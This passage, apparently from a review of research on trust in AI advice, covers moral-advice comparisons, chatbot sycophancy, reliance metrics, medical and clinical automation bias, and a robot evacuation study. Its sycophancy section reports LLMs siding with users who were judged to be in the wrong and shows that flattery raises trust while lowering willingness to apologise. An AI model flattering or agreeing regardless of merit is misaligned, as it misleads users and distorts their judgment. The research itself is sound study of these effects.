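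Two earlier comparisons favoured AI more clearly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an act such as armed robbery was wrong, one written by an undergraduate and the other by GPT-4. Before participants knew that a computer was involved, they rated the AI's reasoning as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, they identified the AI's explanation more often than chance, possibly because it seemed better.

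In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) set a harder standard by comparing GPT-4o with Appiah on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 raters found the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and no less nuanced. However, Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of Appiah's columns.

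These raters judged how good the advice seemed, with no correct answers to check it against. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that raters were responding to the AI's writing style. Meincke and colleagues found a smaller preference after matching the style, which fits this explanation, although their experiment also differed in other ways.

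Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that Appiah attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it found through its broad training. Many readers will agree with an answer close to the average view, and agreement was the strongest predictor of trust in Myers and Everett's experiments. GPT-4 could therefore do well in blind comparisons without having better judgment than Appiah. Researchers could test this by asking raters for their own answers before showing them any advice.

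### Choosing with and without the label

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues gave 642 people five of the same problems each and varied what they knew about the advice.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
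| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

The researchers conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. But they acknowledge that the first group answered a different question from the other two. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a person, so the difference in wording may explain part of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8%.

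The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the label. Naming the sources lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. Participants also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than the AI's when they knew who had written each, but rated the two about the same when they didn't.

Seven points is small compared with the preference for human experts among people who had read no advice. Some of that preference may come from expecting the AI's advice to be poor, an expectation people can correct by reading the advice.

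For four of the 20 problems, however, people who had read both answers chose the AI less often than people who had read neither. These tended to be less emotional problems, such as whether it was all right to move someone's unattended things on a beach. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 answered in more abstract terms. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, but it suggests that vague advice can make people less willing to choose an advisor.

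### Agreeing with a decision and agreeing with its reasons

Blind comparisons do not show what people liked about the advice. Park and colleagues tested whether people prefer an advisor whose decision, reasons or both match their values. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots.

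In one dilemma, the participant's best friend Maya is turning 30 and is anxious about her party, but the participant is behind on a major presentation for work. The table shows the chatbots' replies for someone who values caring for friends more than personal success. The last column shows how often participants chose each chatbot as the one they would want to ask, across all eight dilemmas.

| Chatbot matches the person's | Recommendation | Reason given | Chosen |
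|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya needs a close friend beside her | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Coping with both commitments builds a reputation for reliability | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | An exhausted guest can't be warm, and honesty keeps the friendship strong | 40% |

Participants most often chose the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the other option. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advisors to offer an alternative that still respects what they care about.

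A simpler explanation is that the third chatbot recommended what some participants already wanted to do and gave them a reason they could be proud of. The researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the participant would do. Someone who cares more about friends than success may still want to stay home and prepare.

The participants' values make this more plausible. In the questionnaire, 88% put concern for others above personal success. In half of the dilemmas, the reasons-only chatbot therefore gave most people an unselfish argument for the more self-interested option. For example, it argued for charging a friend for playing the piano at her fundraiser because unspoken resentment would harm the friendship. Participants preferred this chatbot more strongly in those dilemmas. They may have welcomed the advice as permission, as participants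 apparently did when advised to lie about a die roll for money.

The experiment also gives little support to the idea that shared reasons matter more than shared decisions. The first two chatbots recommended the same option for different reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. Participants may not have noticed that the reasons differed. In a separate check of the materials, readers gave such pairs of reasons a rating of only 3.0 for distinctness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

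#### Asking for advice and handing over the task

Participants then considered six concrete tasks, including apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job candidates should advance. They said which chatbot, if any, they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They also said whether they would let one draft a reply to a friend who had asked for advice.

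Participants no longer preferred the reasons-only chatbot. Compared with the first part of the experiment, their choices shifted by 13 percentage points toward the chatbot that matched both decision and reasons, although neither was clearly ahead. Matching decisions may matter more when the advisor will carry them out, because a person who only reads advice can still reject it. But participants could not see what the chatbots would say about these tasks, so their choices may have shifted simply because they had less information.

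Refusals changed more clearly, with participants turning down all three chatbots 12% of the time for consulting, 27% for drafting and 38% for acting. The questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the increase from consulting to acting.

Participants with stronger priorities among their values also refused more often. The third with the strongest priorities rejected a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. Every participant had a chatbot designed to match their values in both decisions and reasons, so a match was often not enough for them to hand over the task. However, all of these choices were hypothetical.

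### A live conversation about real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the donation experiment mentioned earlier, which involved a choice with a real payoff. About 150 of the 572 participants served as advisors. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, they talked it over with either OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of advisor they had.

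Participants rated the LLM's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the human's at 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was nearly as large as the typical spread of ratings within each group (standardised difference d = 0.92). In most experiments on labelled moral advisors, participants rate the human as more trustworthy.

The trusted advisor had no clear effect on what people gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant. The reported test implies that, compared with no advice, the LLM could have lowered donations by up to about £10 or raised them by up to about £1. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large rise in donations than against a moderate fall.

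The advisors' recommendations help explain why more trust did not mean more influence. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it named an amount, it recommended £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. It seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to.

Both kinds of advisor recommended similar amounts, so even people who followed the advice completely would have donated about the same. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more trusted advisor has more influence when its advice differs. To test that, researchers would have to instruct both advisors to argue for the same large or small donation.

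#### Doubts about the human advisor

Everyone who talked to the LLM believed it was an LLM, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed it was a human, despite the researchers' promise not to deceive them. Some of the low ratings for human advisors may therefore have come from participants who thought they were rating a bad chatbot. But among participants who correctly identified their advisor, those who talked to the LLM still trusted their advisor much more than those who talked to a human did, and donations still did not differ.

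The human advisors were also a weak comparison. They were strangers who had joined a paid study, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the LLM wrote 525. A friend, or someone who knew about charities, might have done much better.

The LLM was also more agreeable than human advisors, affirming the participant's plans in 87% of conversations compared with 47%. Both rarely challenged participants openly, the LLM in 0% of conversations and human advisors in 3%.

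### Sycophancy

An advisor's agreement is informative only if the advisor would have disagreed had the person been wrong. People give a sycophantic advisor credit for agreeing, even though it would have agreed with them if they were wrong.

In the earlier worked example, the daughter's confidence in the chatbot rose from 40% to 50% after it recommended the option she already favoured. If it agrees with her on five such questions, and she assumes that it judges each one independently, the same calculation raises her confidence from 40% to 83%. Her confidence would rise just as much if the chatbot were programmed to agree with everyone.

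#### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 LLMs from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their largest contrast came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

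The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The models also endorsed the user's action in 47% of their clear responses to statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Cheng and colleagues report that, across the datasets, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

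Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is argumentative, so comparing chatbots with its users may make the chatbots look unusually agreeable. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used other people's judgments as the standard. In the donation experiment, the human advice came from ordinary participants, and the LLM still affirmed people more often. This LLM was also newer than the models in the Reddit comparison.

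#### What agreement does to trust and judgment

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being one of the Reddit writers whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives, and it either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

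The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval. Trust is rated from 0 to 7, and the other answers from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
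| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval made people surer of themselves, less willing to repair the relationship and more trusting of the advisor. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after disapproval but 50% after approval.

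The second experiment also varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written the reply. Believing that a human wrote it raised trust in the advisor's morals by 1.09 points and in its ability by 0.56 points, but had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or whether they would make amends. Landes and colleagues also found that people could trust an AI less and still be influenced just as much.

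Taking the participant's side raised trust in an advisor's ability slightly more than the human label did (0.68 against 0.56), but the label had the larger effect on trust in its morals (1.09 against 0.68). An AI can therefore make up for some of its disadvantage by agreeing with the participant.

#### Whether the trust was deserved

The approving advisor contradicted what most people thought in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged who was right in the live chats, and some of those participants may have done nothing wrong. The approving chatbot's verdict still didn't deserve trust. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that the researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", whatever they were.

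The researchers had also instructed the other chatbot to treat the actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so its verdict was just as uninformative. Nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference in the table may come from people resenting or believing a chatbot that criticised them, rather than from flattery. They left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as mild approval.

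Participants did not seem to recognise which advisor was biased. They were about equally likely to describe the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective. In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the advisor more objective, although people who liked the verdict may have been more inclined to call the advisor objective.

In the donation experiment, participants noticed that the LLM agreed with them and reassured them more than human advisors did. They did not seem to mind, since those who perceived more agreement rated their advisor as less manipulative, whether it was a human or an LLM.

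These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose participants often chose the chatbot that recommended against the option their values favoured. It is unclear what those participants really wanted, but the two kinds of disagreement also differed. The disapproving chatbot told people they had behaved badly, while the reasons-only chatbot endorsed their values but suggested another course of action. People may accept being told to do something else more easily than being told they were wrong.

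### Why AI advisors win some comparisons and lose others

The table compares experiments that asked people to rate advisors or choose between their answers. The experiments differ in who the AI was compared with, whether participants knew the source of the advice, and whether both advisors used the same words.

| Experiment | Human advisor | Source shown | Same words | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
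| Myers and Everett | Ethics expert, as described to participants | Yes | Yes | Human |
| Cheng and colleagues, second experiment | Another person, as described to participants | Yes | Yes | Human |
| Meincke and colleagues, sources shown | Appiah | Yes | No | Human, slightly |
| Meincke and colleagues, sources hidden | Appiah | No | No | About equal |
| Dillion and colleagues | Appiah | No | No | AI |
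| Aharoni and colleagues | Undergraduates | No | No | AI |
| Maier and colleagues | Another participant | Yes | No | AI, by a wide margin |

Labeling an advisor as AI can lower trust in it even when the alternative has no special expertise. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants thought the human advisor was merely another person, and they still trusted that person more than the AI. This result doesn't fit the explanation that people prefer experts to AI and AI to ordinary people, although the contrast between Appiah and the donation experiment's strangers does.

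Whether the advisors used the same words explains more of the difference in results. When the text is identical, only the label can make a difference, but when each advisor writes its own advice, the AI can offset the label with longer answers, more facts and more agreement. The AI did so easily in the donation experiment against strangers who wrote 65 words, but not quite against Appiah, whose answers were as polished as its own.

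The AI's advantage in these comparisons could come from better advice, better writing or flattery, which would justify different amounts of trust. The donation experiment can't separate these explanations, because the LLM both shared more facts and affirmed people more. Among people who talked to the LLM, the correlation between how agreeable it seemed and how much they trusted it was only 0.22, so agreement probably wasn't the main reason for its high ratings. A better test would compare LLMs that give equally long and well-informed advice and differ only in how readily they agree.

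Newer models may also be better advisors. GPT-4, from 2023, roughly matched Appiah in blind ratings, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, easily beat other participants in live conversation. But the human opponents, tasks and format also differed. None of these experiments tested an old and a new model under the same conditions, so they can't show how much of the AI's success is due to improvements in the models.

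## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When a question has a known answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake or what disease a patient has, researchers can check whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

### Two scores for reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores for experiments in which people answer a question, see an AI's advice and answer again. One score shows how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and the other how often people who were right resist wrong advice:

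relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They leave out cases in which the advice matches the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the AI or on herself. Some researchers do score these cases. For example, one scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe gives people credit for a right final answer when both their first answer and the advice were wrong.

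Suppose a nurse answers 100 questions about drug doses and can revise each answer after seeing a chatbot's. On 30 questions, her first answer is wrong and the chatbot's is right. She switches to the chatbot's answer on 24 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 24/30 = 0.8. On another 10, her first answer is right and the chatbot's is wrong. She keeps her answer on 4 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4.

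A trust rating would not show the six times the chatbot did harm, when she gave up a correct dose for a wrong one. She might rate her trust in it at 6 out of 7, which would seem reasonable because its advice raised her right answers on these 40 questions from 10 to 28.

A low self-reliance score is not always the person's fault. If the nurse had followed the chatbot every time, she would have got 30 of the 40 questions right, two more than she got by choosing when to follow it, but her self-reliance would have been 0. Schemmer and colleagues therefore distinguish random errors, which nobody can spot, from systematic ones, which people may learn to recognise.

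The two scores are most informative together. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people switch to correct advice by the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. For the nurse, this ratio is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that she switched to correct and wrong advice at the same rate.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. That ratio affects how one should interpret the experiment. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it.

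| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Ratio of switching to correct and to wrong advice | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants who saw only the verdict seem to have just been stubborn. They gave up their own answer about as often when the advice was right as when it was wrong. The highlighted words may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the improvement is about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12.

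Trust ratings stayed the same while behaviour changed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed it more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### When people prefer algorithms

Earlier researchers mostly studied whether people prefer humans or algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when it had outperformed a human, because they had seen it make mistakes. Baines and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisors more than against human ones.

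In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They did this when estimating a number from an image and when forecasting romantic attraction or the popularity of songs. Researchers whom the team asked to predict the result expected the reverse. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

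Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) suggested that the task makes the difference, since people relied less on algorithms for tasks that seemed subjective. Romantic attraction sounds subjective, but participants in Logg's experiments made forecasts about it that could turn out right or wrong. People may therefore care less about the topic than about whether the question has an answer that can be calculated.

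*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders judged for each study whether people would see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task called for a personal approach. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and a personal approach seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, in units of the typical spread between people). In all other cases they preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50).

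The review can't show that people's beliefs about AI and the task cause these preferences, because the coders rated the tasks and the participants did not report their own beliefs.

An average across all tasks is not very informative if preferences vary this much. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21) across 440 effect sizes, but they argue that this aversion is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, which covers over 119,000 people, also reports a small, decreasing reluctance.

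#### Rating advice and acting on it

In research on moral advice, AI usually does worse when people rate it than when studies measure its influence on decisions. Two reviews report the reverse for AI in general. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, AI did relatively better when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, an American Marketing Association research summary, describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when deciding whether to accept it, but showed no preference when only evaluating its content.

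The moral experiments may differ because participants rarely have to accept or refuse an advisor. They read advice about Helen or an uncle's laptop and then answer a question, so the advice can influence them even if they would never have asked for it. Their decisions also concern strangers. According to the AMA summary, the preference for human advice weakens when a decision has little personal relevance, so people may be more reluctant to follow an AI's advice about their own father than about a character in a dilemma.

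### Laypeople with medical questions

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a study in the journal *NEJM AI*, used 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. The researchers had GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, answer them. Four physicians checked the AI's answers, and by their ratings 56% were highly accurate and 44% were less accurate.

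In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a selection of these answers without knowing who had written them.

| | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Likelihood of following the advice, from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

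Readers trusted the less accurate answers only 0.2 points less than the more accurate ones, and about as much as the doctors' answers. They were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds of answer.

The less accurate answers were not all wrong. Physicians could rate an answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer that all four rated "maybe" went into the less accurate group. According to the preprint's abstract, inaccurate answers also led people to seek unnecessary medical attention, but the ratings for this did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

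In another experiment, 100 people read the same answers, randomly labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the more accurate AI answers but had no detectable effect on trust in the less accurate ones. This could mean that the label raises trust only when the answer is accurate. But the researchers don't report a direct test of whether the label's effect differed between the more and less accurate answers, and one effect can be significant and the other not by chance.

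People find it harder to get an answer from an AI advisor than to read one they are given. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of patients, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any method they normally would. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

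| | LLMs alone | People using an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as people with an LLM did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Much of the problem was communication. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

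But people also failed to use correct suggestions. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so participants must have left it out of their final answer in at least about half of those conversations. The LLMs suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% of conditions correct. Participants had trouble telling the good suggestions from the bad ones, as people did with the hotel reviews, and do not seem to have trusted the LLMs blindly.

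Bean and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before the conversation, so nobody can calculate the two reliance scores from their results. Participants were also acting out a script, and someone with a real headache would know more about it than a script contains. Newer models may also ask better questions.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Even physicians trained in AI appear to do worse when an LLM gives them advice that contains errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one group received LLM advice with errors and another received error-free advice. All the physicians could choose whether to consult the LLM. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower.

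AI-Rx attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had an AI. Correct advice may have raised one group's score, and wrong advice may have lowered the other's. To separate these effects, researchers need to know how doctors do without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this baseline. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

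Doctors can also reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without being influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions from the audio of every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only about half.

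When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. Counting every match as overreliance would therefore have exaggerated the AI's influence about threefold. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = .09). Overall, the AI made doctors more likely to include the right diagnosis in their list of up to three (74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it). It also made consultations 10.7% longer. The cases were deliberately hard, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

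Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

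The doctors who benefit most from AI may also be the most vulnerable to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, LLM suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

These experiments may overstate how readily doctors copy an AI at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

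### What people take as signs of accuracy

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by other features, such as its sources, its length or how sure it sounds. These cues can be useful on average but still mislead people in important cases.

#### Citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time.

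These averages conceal a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not.

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 34.8% | 92.0% |
| Ratio of switching to correct and to wrong advice | 1.2 | 4.3 |

Paying attention to the sources was sensible. When most of the physicians who checked a question thought a source supported the LLM's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

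The citations may not have caused all of this. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the LLM's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues told them to keep the two judgments separate, but that is hard to do. To measure the effect of citations directly, researchers could randomly assign good sources, irrelevant sources or none to the same wrong answers.

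#### Explanations and length

Explanations can also make people follow advice without helping them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of decisions showing appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not help people distinguish right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If explanations increase agreement with right and wrong advice equally, they help only because the AI is right more often than wrong.

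*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that, compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested length directly in *What large language models know and what people think they know* and found that longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

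Clear writing may affect trust as well as length. In the HealthTap study, the AI's answers were no longer than the doctors', but readers found them easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and broken sentences, so readers may have trusted the AI partly for its clear writing rather than its medical content.

#### Confident wording

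An LLM can calculate how probable its own answer is, and this internal confidence carries some information about whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues found that the standard explanations don't convey this information to users, who overestimate how accurate the answers are. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, for example by including a statement that it was unsure, users estimated its accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

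People may assume a chatbot's answer is reliable just because it is definite. How reasonable this is depends on how often the model produces a guess, rather than "I don't know", when it lacks the answer.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 40 and declines to answer the rest, so 24 of its 84 answers (29%) are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on only 5% of the 40, so 2 of its 62 answers (3%) are wrong. Someone who uses both would need to trust the same confident sentence much less when it comes from the first model, but couldn't tell this from the wording.

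### Interventions and their costs

Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for measures that make people think before they accept advice, such as having them give their own answer first. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that these measures reduce overreliance but increase underuse.

In the nurse's case, that loss could be large. Suppose an intervention made her switch half as often, whether the advice was right or wrong. She would accept 12 correct suggestions instead of 24, and 3 wrong ones instead of 6, so her right answers on the 40 questions would fall from 28 to 19. The intervention would be worthwhile only if replacing a right dose with a wrong one were more than four times as bad as failing to correct a wrong dose.

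Caution therefore makes sense when the AI is often wrong or its errors are especially dangerous. Otherwise, an intervention has to help people tell good advice from bad. The table shows how some interventions performed.

| Intervention | Benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting the words behind a verdict (Schemmer and colleagues) | 9.3 points more switching to correct advice | 2.4 points less resistance to wrong advice, which could be chance |
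| Written explanations (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 2.1 to 3.8 points more appropriate reliance | People got no better at telling right advice from wrong |
| Explanations with examples (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*) | 0.3% to 32.9% more switching to correct advice than with feature-based explanations | 1.0% to 24.6% less resistance to wrong advice than with no explanation |
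| Answering first and other cognitive forcing (*Does More Advice Help?*) | Less overreliance | More underuse |

*Adjust for Trust* proposes changing an AI's explanations according to how much the user seems to trust it. When her trust seems low, the AI explains why its advice might be right, and when her trust seems high, it explains why the advice might be wrong. The study reports that this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% at best among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The method requires the AI to estimate the user's trust correctly.

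Training people to use AI does not reliably protect them from its errors. The physicians in the automation bias trial had such training and still did worse when the LLM made errors. *Does More Advice Help?* reports that AI literacy programmes have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

### Which results apply to moral advice

The two reliance scores apply only to the factual parts of a moral question, such as the father's chance of waking. These parts matter because an invented survival rate could decide the question even if the rest of a chatbot's reasoning were sound. The results on citations, explanations and confident wording apply directly to these factual parts.

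The same results may apply to moral advice, since advice can be clear and confident whether or not the question has a right answer. But readers may resist bad moral arguments better than bad medical ones, at least when the faults are obvious. Most people can't check a claim about a rare skin disease, while almost anyone can see that a reason for breaking a promise is absurd, as the participants who read about fortune-telling squirrels did.

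Park and colleagues cite evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. This is probably a greater problem for moral advice. A nurse who agrees with a wrong dose may still learn of the mistake when the patient reacts badly, but people seldom discover bad moral advice this way, so nothing prompts them to reexamine the argument.

For the same reason, algorithm aversion after errors should be rarer with moral advice. The *Psychological Bulletin* review still predicts aversion, because moral questions seem to call for a personal approach. This prediction fits the low trust ratings that AI moral advisors receive, but it doesn't fit their influence, which has mostly matched that of human advisors.

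Answering before seeing the advice might be more useful for moral questions than for medical ones, even though moral answers can't be scored. In the ChatGPT experiment on trolley dilemmas, some participants apparently mistook the chatbot's view for what they would have thought anyway. If they had written down their own judgment first, they could have seen that they had changed their minds and asked themselves why. As in medicine, though, people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up when the advice is better.

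## Robots, military exercises and public services

Most participants in the studies so far sat at a screen and considered invented cases that had little effect on their own lives. Some researchers have instead staged emergencies with real robots, or had military cadets work beside a robot for months. Others have studied child-protection workers and judges who receive advice from software at work, where a mistake can leave a child in danger or keep someone in jail needlessly.

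### A faulty robot in a staged fire

The best-known robot experiment, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), tested whether people would follow a robot in a fire after seeing it make mistakes. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room to fill in a questionnaire. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, first steered it into the wrong room and around in circles. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked exit they had come in by.

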